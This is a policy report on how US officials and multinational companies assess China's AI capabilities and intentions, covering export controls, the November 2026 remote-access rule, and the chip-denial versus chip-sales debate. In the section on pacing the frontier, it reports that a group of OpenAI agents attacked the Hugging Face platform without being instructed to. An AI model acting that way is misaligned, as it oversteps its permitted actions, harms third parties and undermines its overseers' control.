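# How US policymakers and multinational companies use assessments of China's AI capabilities and intentions

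## What is assessed, who does it and which decisions depend on it

Assessments of China's artificial intelligence are judgements about how good Chinese AI is and what Beijing intends to do with it. American officials rely on them to decide which chips China may buy, which Chinese software federal agencies may run and which Chinese companies American investors may finance. Multinational companies rely on them to decide what to sell in China, whose models to build on and where to put a laboratory. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world in 2025 with R1, an efficient model close to the best American ones. By March 2026, the US intelligence agencies were devoting far more space to AI in their annual public report than they had in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI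 as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

### Capability and intention

A capability assessment is a judgement of what China's AI systems, chips and data centres can do now or will be able to do by a given date. An intention assessment is a judgement of what China's leaders, armed forces or companies aim to do with AI. Anyone with the right equipment can test a Chinese model and score it, but analysts have to infer Beijing's plans from laws, speeches, budgets and past conduct.

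Officials often combine claims about China's capabilities and intentions. Presenting the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate in March 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026) said in one sentence that China was "the most capable competitor in this field", a claim about capability, and that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", a claim about intention. She separated the two when she discussed Taiwan, saying that China is developing the ability to seize the island by force if necessary, but that the agencies judge it will probably try to set the conditions for an eventual peaceful unification.

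Taiwan also shows how one capability can support opposite decisions. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler (2026) argues that AI could shift the balance in a conflict over the island by speeding up military decision-making. Suppose two American officials accept this and agree on how much a shipment of AI chips would help China's armed forces. One believes that Beijing plans to take Taiwan by force within a few years, and would refuse the export licence because the chips would strengthen an army that American troops may soon have to fight. The other believes that Beijing holds its forces in reserve and would rather wait, and might grant the licence because trade gives Beijing a reason to go on waiting. More data about the chips would not settle their disagreement, which is about Beijing's intentions. The dispute over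 the 2026 intelligence assessment is partly about intentions too. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), in The National Interest, faults the agencies for understating China's Taiwan strategy as well as cyber risks.

Analysts usually measure China's AI capability by the gap between the best American and the best Chinese AI, expressed in months, test scores or amounts of computing power. Remler prefers an absolute measure, such as whether a Chinese system can carry out a cyberattack on its own, regardless of what American systems can do. Remler argues that relative rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Which measure is needed depends on the decision. An official whose policy is to preserve a lead has to know the gap, but someone defending a hospital network needs the absolute level.

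### The layers of AI

"China's AI" is too broad to assess as a whole, so analysts divide it into layers, each of which draws on the ones beneath. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes the Chinese industry this way, with computing infrastructure, domestic chip design and data centres at its base. Five layers matter for American decisions.

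The lowest layer is the chips that China can design, manufacture and buy. Above it is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from AI chips in data centres. The Federal Reserve (2025) put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, as of July 2025. Those shares are rough because they come from the AI supercomputers that researchers could observe, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the global total. A count by location also misses remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre outside China and uses them over the internet.

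Models form the third layer. Assessments usually compare frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. A model's quality depends on more than its developer's chips. In written testimony for a House select committee hearing in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan described how Chinese laboratories redesign their models to need less computing power, for example by activating only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. An analyst who knew only China's chip supply would probably underestimate its models.

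The fourth layer is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. A country with weaker models could still benefit more from AI if it adopts them more widely. Defense One reports that the 2026 threat assessment credits China with "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this direction partly to Beijing's policy and partly to the limits Chinese developers face, which both push them to compete in areas other than the frontier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models speed diffusion by making AI cheap to install in factories, logistics networks and robots.

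Military use is the layer with the highest stakes and the least evidence available to outsiders. Gabbard told the Senate that AI could help design weapons and that armed forces had already used it to influence targeting in recent conflicts. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* treats the speed of military adoption as more important than model quality. On that view, a strong civilian industry is only a starting point. Remler notes that Beijing has a national policy of passing civilian advances to the armed forces, but that practical obstacles slow the transfer.

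### Who assesses China for the government

The intelligence agencies produce the most authoritative judgements but show the least evidence for them. The Annual Threat Assessment presents their collective view to the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The public version gives conclusions without sources, so small differences in wording matter a lot. For example, Gabbard's written statement for a hearing attributes an AI-assisted extortion campaign of August 2025 to unnamed "cyber actors", while Defense One's account of that hearing calls the operation China-run.

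The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and publishes evaluations of them. Its mandate is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system). It also manages voluntary agreements with American developers and works with the intelligence agencies. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, by NIST's count. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises its first published evaluation of Chinese models, which found DeepSeek behind American rivals in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a later evaluation found that model to be about eight months behind the frontier.

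NIST now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is part of a White House campaign to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). In federal documents from late 2026, the phrase therefore means AI in general, including ordinary commercial systems, and doesn't imply that a system surpasses people.

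CAISI's mandate and its slowness limit how far others can rely on its assessments. It is charged with both testing models and securing American dominance of international standards, so it is not a disinterested evaluator. By June 2026, Remler found, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each of them weeks or months after the model's release. (It has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month.) Remler wants results within 72 hours of a release. Otherwise, companies that adopt a popular open model in its first week must decide without the government's test results.

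Congress assesses China through hearings, investigations and the standing commission that wrote *Two Loops*. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies, with recommendations and a classified annex. Unlike intelligence agencies, committees propose laws based on their own findings, so they are likely to present those findings as a case for the laws.

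Think tanks supply much of the detail in between. Some test policy arguments. A second piece by Remler, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), opposes both a ban on Chinese models and indifference to their risks. Others provide source material. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates Chinese official documents and notes what is new in them, so that American officials who don't read Chinese can use them.

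### Who assesses China for companies

Companies draw on much of the same public material and add their own. Those considering a Chinese model can test it on their own tasks and learn more about its value to them than they would from a national ranking. Research firms sell or publish broader studies. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, compared the United States and China on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, model performance and compute, and concluded that China still had to overcome problems in computing, chip manufacturing and diffusion. Large banks now have geopolitics units that do similar work for clients. JPMorganChase's unit wrote *Beyond the Benchmarks*, which uses only open sources and deliberately leaves out what the bank has learned from its own tests of advanced models.

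The Washington Post reported on December 8, 2026, that the CIA was giving American AI companies top-secret intelligence and analysis to help them keep their lead over China. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Post's account, which relies on one current and two former US officials. They described a new CIA unit that briefs the companies on China's AI strategy, where Beijing is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese intelligence agencies are trying to obtain. A current and a former official named the recipients as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company.

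The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies declined or did not reply, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The current official said that Congress knew of the arrangement. If the account is right, the briefings depart from a long-standing American rule. President Obama in 2014 barred intelligence collection meant to give American companies an advantage, and President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated the ban. The CIA would not say how the briefings fit with the 2022 order. In a partial precedent from the Cold War, the agency passed stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors, but those contractors were building weapons for the government.

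On December 9, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China was "gravely concerned". She accused US intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets, and promised to protect Chinese businesses.

The named companies compete with Chinese developers and take part in Washington's debates about China policy. Because of the briefings, outsiders may no longer be able to tell whether one of these companies' public claims about Chinese progress comes from secret intelligence, the company's own tests or commercial interest.

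### The decisions

The US government's main instruments are export controls, the Entity List, procurement bans and investment limits. Export controls require a licence to send listed chips, tools or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the department usually refuses. Each decision, whether by the government or a company, depends on judgements about both China's AI capabilities and its intentions.

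| Decision | Who takes it | Question about capability | Question about intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce, with the White House and other departments | How much would the goods add to what China can make or rent? | Would the armed forces benefit? |
| Entity List addition | Commerce, with other departments | What could this organisation do with American technology? | Whom does it work for? |
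| Procurement ban | Congress and federal agencies | Does the product have security flaws? | Would Beijing use them? |
| Investment limit | Treasury and Congress | Would American money or advice speed the company up? | What is the technology for? |
| What to sell in China | Companies | How soon will a local product be good enough? | Will Beijing let customers go on buying? |
| Which Chinese models to buy or use | Companies | Is the model good, cheap and safe enough? | Could its maker or Beijing turn dependence into pressure? |
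| What to fund in China | Investors and companies | Is the firm technically strong? | Will the state help it, direct it or restrain it? |
| What to locate in China | Companies | Are the engineers and suppliers there? | How would Beijing treat the site in a crisis? |

Export controls can change when officials change what they count as Chinese capability. Earlier controls covered chip shipments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to stop Chinese users from getting around the shipping limits through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, and it adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia,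 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The bureau says in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the office that issues a decision may not be the one whose assessment led to it.

### From evidence to decision

Each of these decisions relies on a chain of reasoning, even if no one has written it down. The chain goes from evidence to an estimate of China's capabilities, then to an estimate of its intentions, a forecast of how it will respond, and finally the decision.

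A dispute from the summer of 2026 illustrates the steps of an assessment, from evidence to capability to intention. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results on several tests. American officials accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities. The evidence consists of the test results and any records that support the accusation. The capability estimate depends on how an analyst combines them, since a company that copied much of its model's skill may find it harder to advance alone than its scores suggest. The analyst then has to judge intention, because Moonshot might simply have been saving money, or it might have been serving a state plan to catch up.

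Officials and companies also had to judge how Beijing would respond. After Washington threatened investigations and sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The statement was weak evidence of what Beijing would do next, and its actions a month earlier were a better guide. On June 22, after the United States had added Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. Beijing also took government procurement measures against 46 American companies. An official considering sanctions on Moonshot had to weigh the likely benefit against similar retaliation, and companies with Chinese suppliers had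 to ask whether they would be among the targets.

Assessments of China's intentions are the most likely to rest on a general theory of the Chinese state. Remler argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work, and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party. This is good evidence of what Beijing could demand, but much weaker evidence of what it will demand from a particular company. A procurement ban may need only evidence of what Beijing could do, while a forecast of war needs evidence of what it will do.

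Errors also accumulate along the chain. If an official is 80 per cent confident in each of the four steps before the decision, and errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Some decisions make sense even if one of the steps is wrong. For example, a ban on a model with proven security flaws is justified whatever Beijing intends. Chip controls are more vulnerable to errors because their value depends on what China does after they take effect. Each Chinese response, such as renting access abroad to chips it cannot import, also becomes new evidence at the start of the chain.

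## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of strict chip controls argue that the United States should withhold advanced chips from China now. They believe that Chinese developers are close behind American ones and are held back mainly by a shortage of compute. If China took the lead, they argue, Beijing would use it for military and political ends. They also expect a lead to be worth most once AI does much of the work of building better AI, which they think may be soon.

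Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the fullest version of this case in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper describes two possible outcomes. In one, Washington tightens its controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American developers lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes in its controls open, and Chinese companies catch up or move ahead with the help of American chips.

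The House Select Committee on China takes a similar view. In a 2025 report, it called DeepSeek a Communist Party tool for spying, theft and subverting export controls. In the executive branch, the main officials who hold this view in 2026 are at the Treasury and the National Security Council, and they wrote the November rule on remote access.

Advocates of denying China advanced chips disagree about whether it lacks AI talent. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood's 2026 testimony to the select committee for the America First Policy Institute, lists China's weaknesses as capital, talent and semiconductors. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but lack compute and money. If Mahmood is right about talent, stopping theft would do much to hold China back, and his main recommendation is for better-staffed government AI offices.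 Chips matter more if Anthropic is right. They also want a lead for different purposes. Mahmood speaks of a presidential mandate for AI dominance, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to use part of the lead to slow down.

### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to China and for the tools to make such chips there. The bureau gave mainly military reasons, saying China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and again described the aim as keeping China from technologies that would modernise its armed forces.

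Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech three weeks before the controls. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

These two reasons need different evidence. To justify a control on military grounds, officials have to show that the chips, or models trained on them, would reach China's armed forces. Sullivan's aim only requires them to judge that leadership in AI matters in general, and it extends to companies with no military customers. Later rules have moved closer to his aim, as they increasingly depend on where a company is headquartered rather than on what it does.

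Tarun Chhabra has argued for the controls from both government and industry. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* introduces him as a former technology coordinator on Biden's National Security Council who now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can't do much about China's supply of engineers or electricity, but it can restrict chips because American and allied companies make the best ones.

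### Close behind and short of compute

At the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, 2026, Chhabra estimated that the American lead averaged six to nine months and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. Within a week, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead to weeks. Both estimates are consistent with the claim that China is close. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published both articles.

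The claim about compute is harder to establish. Anthropic argues that developers need chips to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that reveal more efficient methods. It says clever engineering cannot replace compute for long, because the company with more chips can also run more experiments. It cites Chinese executives who name chips as their main constraint. It also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

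The record since 2022 is the best argument against this. If compute decided which country led in AI, the American lead should have grown under the controls. Chow reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more when the controls began, but after almost four years of restrictions it had fallen to months at most.

Anthropic answers that Chinese laboratories stayed close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can cite a small gap as proof of leaks and a large one as proof that the controls work. Amodei gave a more testable version in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. By July 2026 other Chinese developers had joined it,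 so defenders of the theory need to show where those developers got the compute.

The rule on remote access should provide better evidence. If Washington enforces it and limits distillation, Chinese models trained from mid-2027 on should fall further behind. If they keep pace for a year or more, the premise that restricting compute holds back Chinese AI is probably wrong. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would make the result harder to interpret. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review.

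### What Beijing would do with a lead

Anthropic infers Beijing's aims mostly from what China already does with AI. Security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications to repress ethnic minorities. China's armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyber operations. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and link them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build such a model, Anthropic argues, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

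Xinjiang is strong evidence that the party is willing to use AI for repression, but the authorities built that system without frontier models, so it is weak evidence about the value of a lead. The cyber example is more persuasive, since an attacker can use a new model almost at once. Anthropic goes further and says that a government could field new abilities in autonomous targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It offers little support for this claim, and the practical obstacles Remler found in transfers from Chinese companies to the armed forces are evidence against it.

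In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States must keep up with China but asks what it would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or wider adoption. A drone force needs minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines as well as AI. Bauschard considers a lead dangerous only if it gives one side an ability the other cannot counter.

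Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he also warns that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to build far more powerful AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. Denying chips could then bring on the conflict it is meant to prevent, and better evidence about Chinese misuse wouldn't remove that problem.

Procurement records and military exercises could settle part of the dispute by showing how long it takes a Chinese model to go from release to routine use in military units. A delay of a few months would support Anthropic's argument, while a delay of several years would mean that a short lead in models has little military value. Neither result would show how Beijing would react to falling far behind.

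### The argument from recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. It already exists in partial forms, such as models that write their developers' code. In the full form, models would build their successors without human help. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, says that the full form is not yet possible but may be near.

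The argument for acting now depends on a feedback loop. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better models, which then do more of the research on the next models. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, and its research becomes four times as fast once it reaches a certain level of automation. In the six months before the rival reaches that level, the American laboratory makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at its old speed. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still six months behind, but the difference in ability is four times as large. If the rival has fewer chips and speeds up less, it also falls further behind in time.

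With a speed-up of only 1.2 times, the same six months would produce just over seven months of progress, and the argument would be much less urgent. For Rhodium Group, the central question of the chip debate is whether full self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage or takes effect gradually. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins a lasting strategic advantage.

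Some researchers doubt that any break is coming. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, but without a "game changer". Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* takes automation more seriously and cites a forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But it finds the evidence unclear on how much this speeds up progress, because shortages of compute or diminishing returns to research could hold progress back. A shortage of compute would weaken the case for controls by making a sudden break less likely, but strengthen it by making each chip more valuable to the side that has it.

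Amodei says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. This is evidence against predictions that the pace wouldn't change, but faster progress alone doesn't show that the process is self-reinforcing. If the American lead over Chinese developers widens as American laboratories automate more of their research, that would be evidence that it is. If Chinese developers instead keep closing the gap, a short lead is probably not decisive.

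Withholding chips gives Beijing a stronger reason to make its own, so even a reader who accepts the whole argument may doubt that the controls are the right remedy. Anthropic replies that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls and that its chipmakers are still far behind. That reply will be weaker if Huawei's output in 2027 is well above the 2 per cent of Nvidia's that Anthropic cites, because the controls will then have delayed China less than their supporters expected.

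### Why slowing down at home requires slowing China

The same worry about self-improving AI led Amodei to call for slower development in the United States. His September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons. AI was speeding up AI research, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where compliance can be verified.

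China limits how far the second step can go. In Bauschard's account of the argument, democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China moves ahead. Amodei says he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese developers would take the safety risks that American companies had avoided, and if they got through safely, Beijing could dominate democracies militarily.

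The size of America's lead therefore limits how long its companies can slow down without falling behind. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The lead of six to nine months that Chhabra estimates would be too short for that, and a lead of a few weeks would allow almost no delay. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure through tighter controls would be about the length he wants. In Amodei's plan, then, chip controls are meant both to keep America ahead and to give American companies time to slow down. Each delay also uses up some of the lead, so a company that uses a nine-month lead on one delay has none left for the next.

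Beijing rejected the plan within two days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the essay more proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing but also wants to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. This is a serious problem for the third step, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. Anthropic, however, says that talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again calls for safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

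Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Chip controls do hurt those competitors, which is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures against independent ones. However, the company has also slowed some of its own work. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh in *AI* (2026). The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

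### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In his September essay, Amodei had asked Washington to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and it did so two months later. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't freely buy chips for its own site in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean company's data centre.

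The new rule makes the licence requirement depend on the data centre's customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers chips going anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will give Chinese companies "significant" compute. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster for a frontier developer.

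The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. It also applies if an owner buys chips for a permitted purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule still depends heavily on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested.

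A separate rule requires a licence for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. The bureau cites the risk that buyers there will divert chips to China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, subject to reporting requirements. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries.

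The rule also covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foundry outside China make them. American rules already treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is not on the US government's approved or authorised lists. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company is based.

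The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the AI remote access rule for Commerce to issue, but the idea predated the events that sped it up. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help Commerce answer critics who accused it of going easy on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the resulting scandal at Nvidia.

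BIS has published little analysis to support the rule. It says that advances in cloud computing have made it easier for users in restricted countries to access American chips, and that controls on renting chips should match those on shipping them. It gave no figure for how much compute Chinese companies obtain this way, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Officials may have classified estimates, but the published reasoning doesn't show whether the rule removes a tenth of China's advanced compute or half of it. Licence applications due by February should give the government a better count.

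### What Trump and Xi settled in Shenzhen

The rule took effect on November 19, the day President Trump and Bessent met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The new licence requirements therefore stayed in place, and China continued to object to them.

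The leaders did agree on some points about AI itself. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to set minimum safety rules. The two had already agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These promises suggest that Beijing will discuss safety while Washington restricts China's access to chips, which modestly supports Amodei's view that the two can go together. But Beijing gives up little by making them, and they fall far short of the verified limits on development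 that his plan needs.

The rule may not last in its present form. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. The trade truce is up for extension on January 10, 2027, more than a month before existing data centres must have their licences.

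## The case for keeping China dependent on American chips

Supporters of selling chips to China agree that it is close behind in AI, but they doubt that the United States can keep it short of compute for long. They argue that China will either run its AI on American chips or learn to make its own, and that the second would be worse for the United States. They would therefore sell China good chips, but not the best ones, so that Chinese developers keep using American technology and Chinese chipmakers lose customers they need to grow.

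The best-known advocates are Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar when the administration made the two main decisions based on this view.

### The argument for selling

Huang starts from China's strengths outside chips. At a Washington think-tank event in December 2025, published as CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said China had twice as much energy as the United States, had half of the world's AI researchers and could build much faster. He said American chips were "generations ahead", but warned that chipmaking is a manufacturing process and that China is good at manufacturing. He also said China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent.

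At those rates, an industry that doubles its output each year catches up in about five years with a rival that starts ten times larger and grows by 25 per cent a year. But Nvidia has grown much faster than the chip industry as a whole. Huang said Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). If Nvidia and its Chinese rivals both double their output each year, the Chinese companies will not catch up.

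Supporters of chip sales also argue that denying China American chips speeds up its own chipmaking. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. He expects Huawei to take Nvidia's place, as it did with other suppliers in 5G mobile networks. In his account, American policy isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself, and Huawei used that scale to sell equipment across the developing world. The parallel is imperfect, because a protected market helps a company most if it can make enough to supply that market. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that controls on chipmaking tools and memory prevent Huawei from making enough chips.

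Sales would also pay for American research. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, and he says no other market could replace it. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, objected in testimony that Nvidia had repeatedly said it was "sold out" and that its suppliers were short of memory and packaging capacity. While such shortages last, selling a chip to China may mean one fewer for an American customer, and the sale adds little to what Nvidia could have earned by selling the chip at home.

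The argument about software may matter more in the long run. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform the company has built up over some 25 years. Sacks said in Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025) that China has several hundred thousand AI developers who would rather stay with Nvidia but will write for Huawei's chips if they have to. In April 2026 Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei's chips, according to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026). Chinese open models spread around the world, so buyers in other countries might then choose the hardware that suits those models.

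Finally, dependence might give Washington leverage, because it could threaten to cut off sales. This is the least developed part of the case. Chips that China has already received keep working, so the threat affects only future shipments and support. Each time Washington carries out the threat, it also gives Chinese customers more reason to find another supplier. Rhodium Group calls the whole approach a bet that China's dependency will turn into strategic leverage.

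These arguments rest on a forecast about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction". If no sudden breakthrough is coming, the country whose technology the world uses may gain more than one that is a few months ahead. But if AI is about to speed up its own development, as Anthropic believes, extra chips would reach China just when they are most valuable.

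### Who makes the case and what they stand to gain

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused its CEO, Jensen Huang, of boosting profits by putting national security at risk. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records her charge that he had lied to the public to justify the sales. Huang told the hearing that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first, and he conceded that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims about Huawei independently, since he competes with the company and is a frequent source on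 how good it is.

Sacks's interests are less clear. Transformer, whose main funder has close links with Anthropic, lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among his investments. Some of these companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they might prefer that fewer went to China. He had also defined winning the AI race as winning market share for American technology, and selling chips to China directly serves that goal.

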